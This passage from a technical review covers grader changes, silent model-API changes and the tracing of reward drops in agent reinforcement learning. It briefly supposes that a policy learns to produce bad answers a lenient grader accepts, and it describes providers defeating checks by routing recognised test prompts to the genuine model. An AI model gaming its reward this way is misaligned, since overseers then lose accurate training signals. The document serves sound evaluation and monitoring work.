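AllSpark Team's *Iris* (2026), a report on two search agents, describes a judge that needs no distillation. The team runs several copies of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B inside its training cluster. The model compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer and returns a pass or a fail. It also summarises the web pages that the agent reads. The team hosts the model itself to avoid depending on external APIs for these two jobs during training, although the agents still search the live web.

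With this setup, no provider can retire or change the judge, and the team sets its own limits on calls. But it needs far more computing power than an eight-billion-parameter judge, and it can make faults harder to trace. The same copies of the model write the summaries and grade the answers, so an overload or a wrong setting could damage both at once. If the reward then fell, the agent might have read poor summaries, the judge might have rejected good answers, or both.

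The larger agent, Iris-pro, started from the same Qwen model as its judge. If that model tends to confuse two people with similar names, the agent may give the wrong name and the judge may accept it. The reference answer reduces this risk, because comparing two short answers is much easier than assessing a whole rollout, as OpenWebRL's judge has to do.

### Changing graders during a run

A team may have to change graders mid-run, for example because a provider is about to retire the old one. If the average reward then rises, the policy may have improved or the new grader may be more lenient. To find out, the team can have both graders score the same stored rollouts. The rollouts are identical, so any difference in the pass rate must come from the grading.

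The table gives an illustrative result for 500 stored rollouts.

| | New grader passes | New grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader passes | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Old grader fails | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

The change in the grader raises the pass rate from 60 to 66 per cent. If the reward in the training run rises from 60 per cent just before the change to 68 per cent soon after it, only about 2 of those 8 points can come from the policy.

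Even those 2 points are uncertain, because 500 rollouts give only an estimate of the shift. Let n be the number of rollouts, g the number that only the new grader passes, and h the number that only the old one passes. The shift is (g − h)/n, and its standard error is

√(g + h − (g − h)²/n) / n

With g = 45, h = 15 and n = 500, the standard error is 1.5 points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift runs from about 3 to 9 points. If each grader had scored a different set of 500 rollouts, the standard error would have been about twice as large.

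The team can't work out the size of the shift from the agreement rate alone. The two graders in the example agree on 88 per cent of rollouts. If each had passed 30 rollouts that the other failed, they would agree just as often, but there would be no shift. The distilled judge in *OpenWebRL* disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 51 of 500 rollouts, so the shift could be anything up to 10.2 points in either direction.

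The shift also changes as the policy improves. In the example, the new grader passes 95 per cent of the rollouts that the old one passed (285 of 300) and 22.5 per cent of those that it failed (45 of 200). If the old grader's pass rate is p, then

new pass rate = 0.95p + 0.225(1 − p)

When p is 60 per cent, this gives 66 per cent, a shift of six points. The shift is 14 points when p is 30 per cent and half a point when p is 80 per cent, giving about 44 and 80.5 per cent respectively, so subtracting six points from every later score would be wrong. The 22.5 per cent may also change, since a policy trained with the new grader may learn to produce more of the bad answers that this grader accepts. The team should repeat the comparison with fresh rollouts while the old grader is still available.

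Overlap scoring doesn't show which grader is right, so people need to check the 60 rollouts on which the two disagree. If most of the 45 that only the new grader passed were successful, the six-point difference mainly comes from correcting the old grader's mistakes, much as Perspective's later version corrected the score for the football club.

In group-relative training, a team should switch graders only between groups, so that the algorithm never compares rewards from a lenient grader with rewards from a stricter one.

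At the price per call in *OpenWebRL*, the comparison would cost about $6 for 500 verdicts from GPT-4.1. A team can still make the comparison after the provider retires the old grader, if the team has kept the old verdicts and all the inputs to that grader, including any screenshots. Pozzobon and colleagues similarly recommend that the organisers of benchmarks like HELM rescore a fixed set of texts each time they add a model, and rescore all the earlier models if those scores have changed.

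## Can a customer detect that an API has changed?

A customer can often detect that a model API has changed, and for some APIs the check costs less than a dollar a year. It is much harder to find out what changed and whether it affected a score.

A dated snapshot name identifies the weights the provider intends to serve. The same weights can still produce different answers if the provider stores them at lower numerical precision (quantisation, which saves memory and computing), updates the serving software, switches to different chips, routes some requests to a misconfigured server or adds hidden instructions to the prompt. A provider can also change the weights and keep the name.

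### Incidents behind a fixed name

In August and September 2025, bugs at Anthropic degraded the answers of several Claude models. According to status notices quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August. Another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) later added Opus 3 to the list. According to the notices, the first bug affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's postmortem for a peak of 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and mentions routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. The two figures can both be correct, since the first covers a month and the second only its worst moment. A customer could not use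 either figure to work out which of its own requests went wrong.

OpenAI investigated its coding agent, Codex, after users complained that it had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the company removed it. A bug in how the system chose tokens made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in under 0.25 per cent of sessions. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and planned to remove 80 more, which suggests how much can change between a customer's request and the model.

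Anthropic had another series of problems in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. The dates and causes in the table come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Period in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Cleared old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug kept clearing it on every later turn | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
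| 16 to 20 April | Added an instruction to keep answers short | A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

The problems affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API. Two teams using the same model on the same day could therefore have got different results if one called the API directly and the other used the SDK. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and the instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing.

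Providers sometimes announce a problem before they understand it. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of the API, including the batch API, and gave no cause in its first notice. A team that grades in batches could still have paused until the incident was over.

Other changes are deliberate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and users received a notice each time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement omitted another safeguard, which operated without notifying users. The original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), described it as interventions that "limit Claude’s effectiveness" on requests for frontier model development, such as building distributed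 training infrastructure.

Anthropic reversed this within days and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model, according to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026). In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said the API will return a reason when it refuses a flagged request. Under the original safeguard, a team using Fable 5 to judge coding agents could have had a weaker judge only for rollouts about training infrastructure, and test prompts on other topics would not have revealed the problem.

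### One open-weight model on several hosts

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same one, but their answers differ. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested hosts of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and should therefore repeat itself exactly. They sent the hosts 100 prompts and ran the same prompts on their own copies of the models. The hosts' outputs never matched the local ones exactly.

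Hosts can return different answers without serving worse models, because GPU calculations vary slightly and one different token can change everything after it. A customer therefore can't rely on the most obvious check, which is to save one answer and see whether the API still returns it word for word. Moving a judge to another host during a training run also changes the grader, even if the weights are identical.

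### Repeated test prompts

A customer can send a fixed set of test prompts at intervals and compare the pass rates. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to the problem by running several benchmarks on versions of ChatGPT. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) object that these were openly different versions and that the approach needs thousands of queries. The 2023 study was therefore evidence that a new version can behave differently, which matters to anyone using an alias, but it was not evidence that a pinned version had changed.

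The number of queries is a serious obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that each run uses 200 independent test prompts and that the model passes 80 per cent of them. With pass rate p and n prompts per run, the standard error of the difference between two runs is

√(2p(1 − p)/n) = √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.04

The standard error of the difference between two runs is 4 points, so a difference has to reach about 8 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A real drop of 8 points would go undetected half the time. A drop would have to be about 12 points to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. Detecting a 2-point drop with the same reliability would take about 6,500 prompts per run.

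Faults that affect only some requests are even harder to detect. If 16 per cent of requests reach a faulty server and the pass rate on those requests falls by 20 percentage points, the overall pass rate falls by 3.2 points. The customer would need about 2,600 prompts per run to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop.

The calculation above assumes that each run uses a fresh set of prompts. Pairing the runs, by using the same prompts in both, makes a change much easier to detect because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Suppose the model always passes 140 of the 200 prompts, always fails 20, and passes the other 40 half the time. The pass rate is still 80 per cent, but only those 40 prompts add noise, and the standard error falls to 2.2 points. Asking every prompt five times in each run reduces it to 1 point, so a change of 2 points becomes significant. With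 fresh prompts in each run, the same repetition would only reduce the standard error from 4 points to 3.5.

Even carefully run benchmarks can miss a change, because a different model can score about the same. Cai and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with a version quantised to 8 bits. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the original scored 78.2 per cent and the quantised version 77.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the quantised version scored higher, at 33.2 per cent against 29.6. For a judge model, an unchanged average is only partly reassuring, since individual verdicts may have changed in both directions.

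### Two-sample tests on outputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same source, without asking whether any of them is correct. The best-known version for language models is Model Equality Testing, developed by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin. The customer samples several answers to the same prompts from each source and counts how many tokens agree, position by position. If k(x, y) is that count for two answers, the test measures

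MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from before the suspected change, y and y′ are answers from after it, and E is the average. If nothing has changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the measure is close to zero. To judge whether a result is large enough to matter, the customer pools all the answers, splits them at random many times and recalculates the measure for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a result at least as large as the real one.

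The test can detect a change in writing style even when accuracy stays the same, but it often misses small changes. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, it detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than a fifth of the time. It did better on larger models, but when only 20 per cent of the answers came from the 8-bit version and the rest from the original, it reported a change about as often as it would have if nothing had changed. The Sonnet 4 bugs affected a similar share of requests at their peak, though a bug may distort answers more than quantisation does.

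Text classifiers are no better at this task. Classifiers trained by earlier researchers could tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to distinguish original and quantised versions of one model, its accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Log probabilities

Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, which can reveal changes that don't show in the text. Suppose a judge's probability of "SUCCESS" on a rollout falls from 90 per cent to 85 per cent after a change. At temperature 0, the verdict is "SUCCESS" both times. If the customer sampled verdicts at temperature 1, it would need about 700 from before the change and 700 from after to have an 80 per cent chance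 of noticing the difference.

The log probability has moved from −0.105 to −0.163. It varies a little between identical requests, because other customers' requests share the same batch and successive requests may run on different GPUs. If this variation has a standard deviation of, say, 0.03, the difference between two averages of ten requests has a standard error of 0.013. The shift of 0.057 is more than four times as large, so ten requests before the change and ten after are enough to detect it.

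Chauvin and colleagues' method, logprob tracking, applies this idea to a prompt that consists of the single letter "x". It requests one token of output and records the log probabilities of the top candidates. For each token i, it takes the average log probability in the old sample (a) and in the new one (b). The statistic is the average gap over all m tokens that appear in either sample:

S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

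If a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list. It then computes a p-value from random splits of the pooled responses, as in the two-sample test on text.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange, which produces 58 slightly altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, adding random noise to its weights or removing some of them. Fine-tuning ranges from 1 to 512 steps, each on a single conversation. They applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cost is for a year of hourly monitoring at the GPT-4.1 prices they used.

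| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It had more trouble with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. In one of the models, a LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step. The confidence intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so logprob tracking's clearest advantage over repeated questions is its price. The 14 cents a year covers one request an hour, so collecting a sample of ten takes ten hours. A customer who wanted an answer within the hour could send ten requests every hour for about $1.40 a year.

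The method works only with providers that return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints (each one model at one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 23 per cent returned log probabilities. In Cai and colleagues' survey of March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock didn't offer them at all. Providers can also restrict access later. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

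For other APIs, Chauvin and colleagues published a method in 2026 that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, an ordinary prompt always produces the same first token, even after a small change in the model. A border input produces a mixture of tokens, and a tiny change can break the tie and leave only one. To find border inputs, the customer sends random prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the production APIs they tested, and monitoring costs about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only methods. But the customer must be able to set the temperature, which Anthropic's API version of October 2026 no longer allows.

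### Changes found in live APIs

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking on 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for a year, and the last row includes providers not listed.

| Provider | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 |
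| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten providers | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 |

At the average rate, a 70-day training run like *DR Tulu*'s would have about a 15 per cent chance of a suspected change in any one endpoint it used, or 34 per cent at Fireworks' rate. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so open weights did not make the hosted service stable. OpenAI had no suspected changes, which is probably not luck, since the average rate would have produced about six.

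These counts leave out small changes. An hourly test at the 5 per cent level would raise about 440 false alarms a year per endpoint, so the researchers set a far stricter threshold. They counted a change only if S was both above 1 (meaning that token probabilities had typically moved by a factor of 2.7) and far outside the endpoint's usual range. A single step of fine-tuning would fall far short of that threshold. The monitoring therefore found no large change at OpenAI, but it can't rule out small ones.

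None of the suspected changes has been confirmed. Of the providers the researchers contacted, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Unofficial resellers

The risk is greater when a customer buys access from an unofficial reseller, because the reseller may supply a different model from the start. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these resellers in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Researchers use them because they are cheaper or because the official API isn't available in their country. Four of the 17 have since closed.

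Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers, 24 endpoints in all. They used a fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, which sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.8 per cent) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but the match was unusually weak.

| Closest match among the 11 | Endpoints | Example |
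|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 | Qwen2.5-7B instead of GPT-4o-mini |
| An older or non-reasoning DeepSeek model | 3 | DeepSeek-Chat instead of DeepSeek-Reasoner |
| A newer or larger model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini |

The last row suggests that not all 11 were frauds. A reseller has little reason to supply GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5-mini, so the fingerprint may be wrong there. It may also be wrong for two endpoints in the first row, which were sold as GPT-5 and identified as GLM-4-9B but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a competition maths test. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.3 per cent on that test, so GLM-4-9B almost certainly didn't write those answers. The resellers may have sent different requests to different models. In a controlled test, LLMmap wrongly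 flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, but the test covered only three honest setups and three dishonest ones.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee quality either. Gemini-2.5-flash matched at all three resellers, yet its accuracy there on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers switched off or shortened the model's reasoning to save money. A limit that cut answers short could have a similar effect, and a customer testing from outside can't distinguish the two.

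A dishonest provider can also defeat these checks by recognising test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to customers is reliable against such a provider. They see more promise in hardware attestation, where a chip certifies which software it is running. For a judge model, buying from the official provider removes most of this risk.

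### From a detected change to a changed reward

An alarm means that the API's outputs have changed, but the change may not affect any reward. In the Codex investigation, OpenAI found that its software had begun to add two extra newlines around the description of the model's tools. A sensitive test might well detect that, but OpenAI concluded that it did not affect performance. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably just as harmless, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. This suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

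A change can also affect rewards without setting off an alarm. Logprob tracking checks only the first token after a very short prompt, so it could miss a fault that appears only with long inputs, such as a judge prompt containing a whole rollout. A sensible schedule would be a cheap general check every hour and a more expensive one, using the judge's real prompts, every few days and after any alarm.

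The more expensive check is to regrade stored rollouts, as the team would when changing graders on purpose. This measures the change in units of reward, but the team also needs to know how many verdicts normally differ between two gradings on the same day. Running a frozen reference policy (a model that doesn't change) at intervals extends the check to the search tools and sandboxes.

Even a real change in the judge may be too small to matter for training. Suppose that 16 per cent of judge calls reach a faulty server, which rejects an extra 10 per cent of correct answers. The judge's overall false-negative rate then rises by 1.6 points. If the false-negative rate was 20 per cent before and the false-positive rate is 10 per cent, the strength of the training signal (1 minus the sum of the two rates) falls from 0.70 to 0.684, a loss of about 2 per cent. If the same judge grades a benchmark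 on which an agent gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the measured score falls by about 1 point, which could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

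## How can a fall in reward be traced to the model or to the service?

When the reward falls, most teams would start by reading some of the rollouts that scored zero. Those scores already reflect a choice about what to blame on the agent, because the training code has to score every rollout, including those that ended for reasons the agent didn't cause. Its scoring rules determine whether a broken website lowers the reward curve or leaves it unchanged.

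### How OpenWebRL scores a failed rollout

*OpenWebRL* records two groups of reasons for a rollout ending. In the first, the agent finished, ran out of steps, exceeded a length limit or made repeated format errors. In the second, the cause was an error in the browser environment, a failed sandbox or a failure to start. The scoring rules treat these endings differently. The system also logs server delays, error traces, memory use, uptime and request counts.

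| How the rollout ended | Reward | Who bears the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated format errors | −1 | The agent |
| No steps left, or no final answer | 0 | The agent |
| Error in the browser environment | 0 | The agent |
| The judge's reply can't be parsed | 0 | The agent |
| The judge timed out | Can be masked | Nobody |
| The infrastructure failed | Can be masked | Nobody |

An environment error and an unreadable verdict both count against the agent, though it may have caused neither. The distinction between environment errors and infrastructure failures matters most, because the two can interrupt the agent in much the same way but affect the reward curve differently. If a website causes an error halfway through a rollout, the rollout can score 0 and lower the reward curve, making the policy look worse. If the team's own sandbox crashes, the code can mask the rollout, and the only sign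 of trouble is fewer usable rollouts.

The termination reason also depends on how the agent responds to a fault. Suppose a site starts to block the browser. If this raises an error, the rollout is recorded as an environment failure. If the agent keeps trying until it has no steps left, the rollout is recorded as out of steps. If the agent gives up and reports that the site is blocked, the rollout is recorded as finished, and the judge will probably fail it. All three rollouts would then score 0, but only the first is attributed to the environment, so a count of termination reasons will probably understate how many failures the site caused.

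The OpenWebRL researchers read 100 failed rollouts from Online-Mind2Web evaluations run without the paid browser service. They attributed 51 to access and environment problems, 27 to weak reasoning or missing knowledge, 13 to mistakes in seeing or operating the page, and 9 to unclear tasks or judge errors. In the 51 access and environment failures, the agent had typically followed a reasonable strategy. Such failures may make up a smaller share in training, because the researchers removed tasks on unstable websites from the training set.

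Two other features of OpenWebRL can hide a fault from anyone who looks only at average reward. First, it discards groups in which all five rollouts receive the same reward and keeps sampling until it has 48 usable groups. This keeps many environment failures out of the update. But a team that plots only the rewards of the kept groups will miss a site that fails completely, because the failure only raises the number of discarded groups. Second, OpenWebRL can blacklist unreachable sites, and average reward may then rise just because the least reliable sites are gone.

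Researchers disagree about whether to blame the agent or the tool when a tool fails and the agent copes badly. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) counts a step as contributing to a failure if the agent "fails to handle a tool error" and nothing later corrects the mistake. Under this definition, an agent that gives up after one timeout is at fault. Yin and colleagues instead attribute any ending that stems from tool instability to the tool. The first rule is more useful for making an agent sturdier, and the second for deciding whether to contact the provider. If the log records both the tool error and the agent's response, the developer can apply either rule later.

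Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, which draws on work on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, advises that an environment failure rate above 5 per cent means the problem lies in the training software, not the model. Exceeding this threshold is a good reason to investigate, but its meaning depends on whether the team counts failed calls or failed rollouts. If calls fail independently and one failure ruins a rollout, then 5 per cent of 20-call rollouts will fail when only 0.26 per cent of calls do. The count also misses a fault that Auriel W lists separately, in which the software returns a default value after a timeout instead of an error, because the log records the call as a success.

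### Three controls for a whole run

Reading rollouts doesn't help much when a service has changed without returning an error. The team then needs to compare cases that differ as little as possible. Three such comparisons are useful, and each holds something different constant.

| Control | Held constant | Free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Run a frozen reference policy on today's service | Policy and tasks | Tools and grader |
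| Regrade stored rollouts with today's grader | Policy, tasks and tool results | Grader |
| Replay recorded tool responses to today's policy | Tasks, tool results and, if the team has kept it, the grader | Policy |

A frozen reference policy is usually a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved earlier in the run. The team runs it at intervals on the same tasks with the same settings. Apart from chance, its score can change only if something other than the weights has changed. That could be the team's own software, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a provider is at fault. The team should host the reference policy on its own systems so that no provider can change it.

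A fixed answer can do part of the same job with much less compute. Before training, Yan and colleagues' system checks that each coding task's reference patch passes, which catches a grader that rejects good work, and that an empty patch fails, which catches one that accepts anything. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. It tests only the grading, because using a stored patch involves no web searches or page visits.

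Regrading stored work isolates the effect of the grader. In one of several examples from Yan and colleagues' records, correct reference patches failed under the grader's default time limit of 300 seconds for tests, but passed when the team regraded them with a limit of 1,800 seconds. The patches were the same, so the time limit must have caused the failures.

In another experiment, the team graded in reused sandboxes and repeated each grading in a fresh one. The verdicts agreed in 3,642 of 3,646 cases. Three of the four disagreements came from a single sandbox with faulty test software, and the fourth came from an unreliable test.

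Regrading can also measure how much damage a known fault did. Yan and colleagues applied better tests to patches that had earned rewards on the two Django tasks whose official tests accept an empty patch. In one campaign, between 19.0 and 22.9 per cent of these patches failed. The error rate on these two tasks was high, but the wrong labels made up less than 0.4 per cent of all labels in the campaign.

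### Separating the policy from the service

The results of the controls can be arranged in a two-by-two table. In this illustrative example, the scores are percentages of the same set of tasks. The old policy is a checkpoint from before the service changed, and the new policy is the current one.

| | Old service | New service |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60 | 50 |
| New policy | 63 | 52 |

Without controls, the team sees a score of 60 before the change and 52 now. It might conclude that training damaged the policy and return to the old checkpoint. That would lower the score further, because the old checkpoint would score only 50 today.

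The fall of 8 points has three parts:

policy effect = 63 − 60 = +3

service effect = 50 − 60 = −10

interaction = 52 − 63 − 50 + 60 = −1

The new policy raised reward by 3 points, the change in the service lowered it by 10, and the interaction between the two lowered it by 1 more, for a total of −8. The interaction is the extra point the new policy lost when the service changed: it lost 11, while the old policy lost 10. If the team wants just two numbers, it can average the policy's effect over both versions of the service, and the service's effect over both policies. This gives +2.5 for the policy and −10.5 for the service, which also add up to −8.

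Part of an interaction of −1 can arise because the new policy succeeds more often, so the interaction doesn't necessarily mean that the new policy is more fragile. If the new service ruins one in six of the rollouts that would otherwise have succeeded, the old policy falls from 60 to 50 and the new one from 63 to 52.5. The new policy therefore loses 0.5 more than the old one, which accounts for half of the interaction.

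The team doesn't need the 63 if it only wants to know whether training is still working. On today's service, the frozen policy scores 50 and the new policy scores 52, which is 2 points higher. The full table helps if the team also wants to know how the policies would compare if the provider repaired the service.

The team can split the service effect further by regrading the old policy's stored rollouts. If today's grader passes 57 per cent of them instead of 60, the grader accounts for 3 of the 10 points. The other 7 come from the tools, or from the grader becoming stricter only about the kind of rollout the new tools produce.

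Real scores are less precise than the ones in the table. If each score comes from 500 independent rollouts, the service effect of −10 has a standard error of 3.1 points, so it is clearly more than chance. The policy's 2-point gain on the new service has a standard error of 3.2 points and could easily be chance. A team would need about 9,800 rollouts from each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of that size. Pairing the results by task would reduce that number. The interaction has a larger standard error, 4.4 points, because it combines the errors of all four scores.

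The table is also valid only if nothing else changed. If the training code has blacklisted some sites or moved on to harder questions, the 60 and the 52 come from different tests. The team should therefore fill in the table using a fixed set of tasks rather than the tasks the training run used that week.

### When replay runs out of recordings

The 63 is the hardest of the four numbers to obtain because the old service no longer exists. Replay can return an old response only if somebody recorded the request. A policy that has learned to write better queries sends requests that nobody recorded, so replay works worst for the policies that have changed the most.

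StableToolBench's cache had the same weakness. It matched a smaller share of calls from newer models than from the older models that had helped to fill it. Even a high match rate per call can leave few rollouts that run entirely on recordings. If each call independently has a 97 per cent chance of matching a recording, 54 per cent of 20-call rollouts will run entirely on recordings. At 90 per cent, 12 per cent will. In practice the misses probably cluster, since one new result leads to further new queries, so the share of rollouts without a miss would be somewhat higher.

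Each way of handling a missing response introduces a different error:

- An empty result penalises the new policy for searching differently.
- A call to the live service brings back the change that replay was meant to exclude.
- A response written by another model may contain facts that were never on the web.
- Dropping the rollout keeps the cases in which the new policy behaves most like the old one, so the two will look more alike than they are.

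A copy of the underlying data is better than a list of old responses because it can be used to answer new queries. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with changing geographic information, keeps two archives for each failed run. One contains the agent's actions, observations and tool responses. The other reconstructs the geographic environment, including information that was publicly available at the time. *LiveGeo* uses these archives to explain failures, but the second kind could also supply responses for a new policy. This is practical for a map or a limited collection of documents, but nobody can store the whole web as a search engine indexed it on a particular day.

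Replay can go wrong even when every request has a recorded answer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether a run restored from a saved state would continue as the original had. They used 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random, with a fixed rule choosing the actions instead of a language model. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always agreed. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5 per cent of calls failed, and in 20 when 20 per cent failed.

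The saved states lacked the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls would fail. Once the researchers saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original. The final grades had agreed even before this fix, so comparing only the grades would not have revealed the problem.

A team should therefore test its replay system on the old policy before using it on the new one. In the example above, the old policy should score 60 again with its own recorded responses. If it scores 57, replay lowers the score by about 3 points, and the team should compare the new policy's replay score with 57.

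### A 2.33-point drop with three possible causes

Even a carefully planned experiment can't isolate a cause if several things change at once. Yan and colleagues compared their original grading system with a modified one in six pairs of training runs. They pre-registered the comparison, fixing the measurements and analysis before the first run. At the end, they tested every model on the same 112 new tasks, with eight attempts per task, and graded them all in fresh sandboxes.

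Models trained with the original system passed 48.4 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 46.1 per cent for models trained with the modified system. The difference was 2.33 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.43 to 4.22). The modified system did worse in five pairs and tied in one.

The researchers also report a second test, which makes fewer assumptions and gives a p-value of 0.0625. This is the probability that all the differences would point the same way if each were equally likely to be positive or negative. With five nonzero differences, that probability is 2 in 32, the lowest p-value the test can give. The drop may well be real, but six pairs are too few to be sure.

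Unlike the original, the modified system excluded three training tasks that had failed the check with reference and empty patches, graded in a limited pool of reusable sandboxes, and required authentication to access them. Yan and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the drop to any one of these changes from this experiment.

The experiment's records make some explanations less likely. The system repeated every grading from a reused sandbox in a fresh one, and the few disagreements came from unreliable tests, so reuse probably didn't produce many wrong rewards. The excluded tasks had supplied only 2.5 per cent of the graded rollouts in the original runs, though removing them still changed the training data. Delay is another possible explanation. About half of the gradings in the modified system waited for a new sandbox, typically for 39 seconds. The model kept training on other rollouts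 in the meantime, so the wait could have changed which rollouts it learned from and how out of date they were, but the experiment didn't test this.

The team could have separated the effects of the three changes by training models with all eight combinations of them. Three runs of each combination would make 24 runs, twice as many as the team used, and each change would be present in 12 runs and absent from 12. Testing the changes one at a time would be less efficient, because 24 runs would allow only six for the original system and six for each change.

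Outside services make this kind of confusion more likely because the team doesn't choose when they change. If a provider updates its search engine in the same week that the team starts using a new judge, the team can't separate the two effects from the reward curve alone, but it can do so with the frozen policy and the stored rollouts if it has kept them.

### Instability that begins after tool calls

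Some training problems look like service faults because they appear right after the agent uses a tool. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes one in which the loss, the reward and the average distance from the reference model stayed stable while a small share of the updates became more and more extreme.

The cause is that many training algorithms weight their updates by the probability that the current policy gives a token, divided by the probability that a reference version gave it. If a token's probability rises from 50 to 55 per cent, this ratio is 1.1. If another token's probability rises from 1 to 6 per cent after an unusual tool result, the increase is also 5 points, but the ratio is 6. The variance of the update depends on the square of the ratio, which is about 1.2 in the first case and 36 in the second. As training goes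 on and the agent uses tools more, a growing share of its tokens come after text that the reference version would rarely have seen.

Microsoft found the problem by measuring the largest ratios separately for tokens before and after tool calls. These ratios grew steadily after tool calls and stayed fairly stable elsewhere. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. The experiments were small and short, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does in large runs.

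According to Microsoft, engineers often wrongly blame the optimiser when reward falls. It would be just as natural to suspect the tools. A frozen policy helps find the cause because its weights don't change, so it can't become unstable. If its score holds steady while the training policy's score falls, the tools and the grader are probably working. In that case, the training policy should also do badly on recorded tool responses.

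The two causes can also occur together. If a search provider changes the layout of its results, the frozen policy may handle the new layout well and keep its score, but the layout could still be unfamiliar enough to produce extreme ratios during training. The service change would then have triggered the instability even though the service was working properly.

### Can another model find the failing step?

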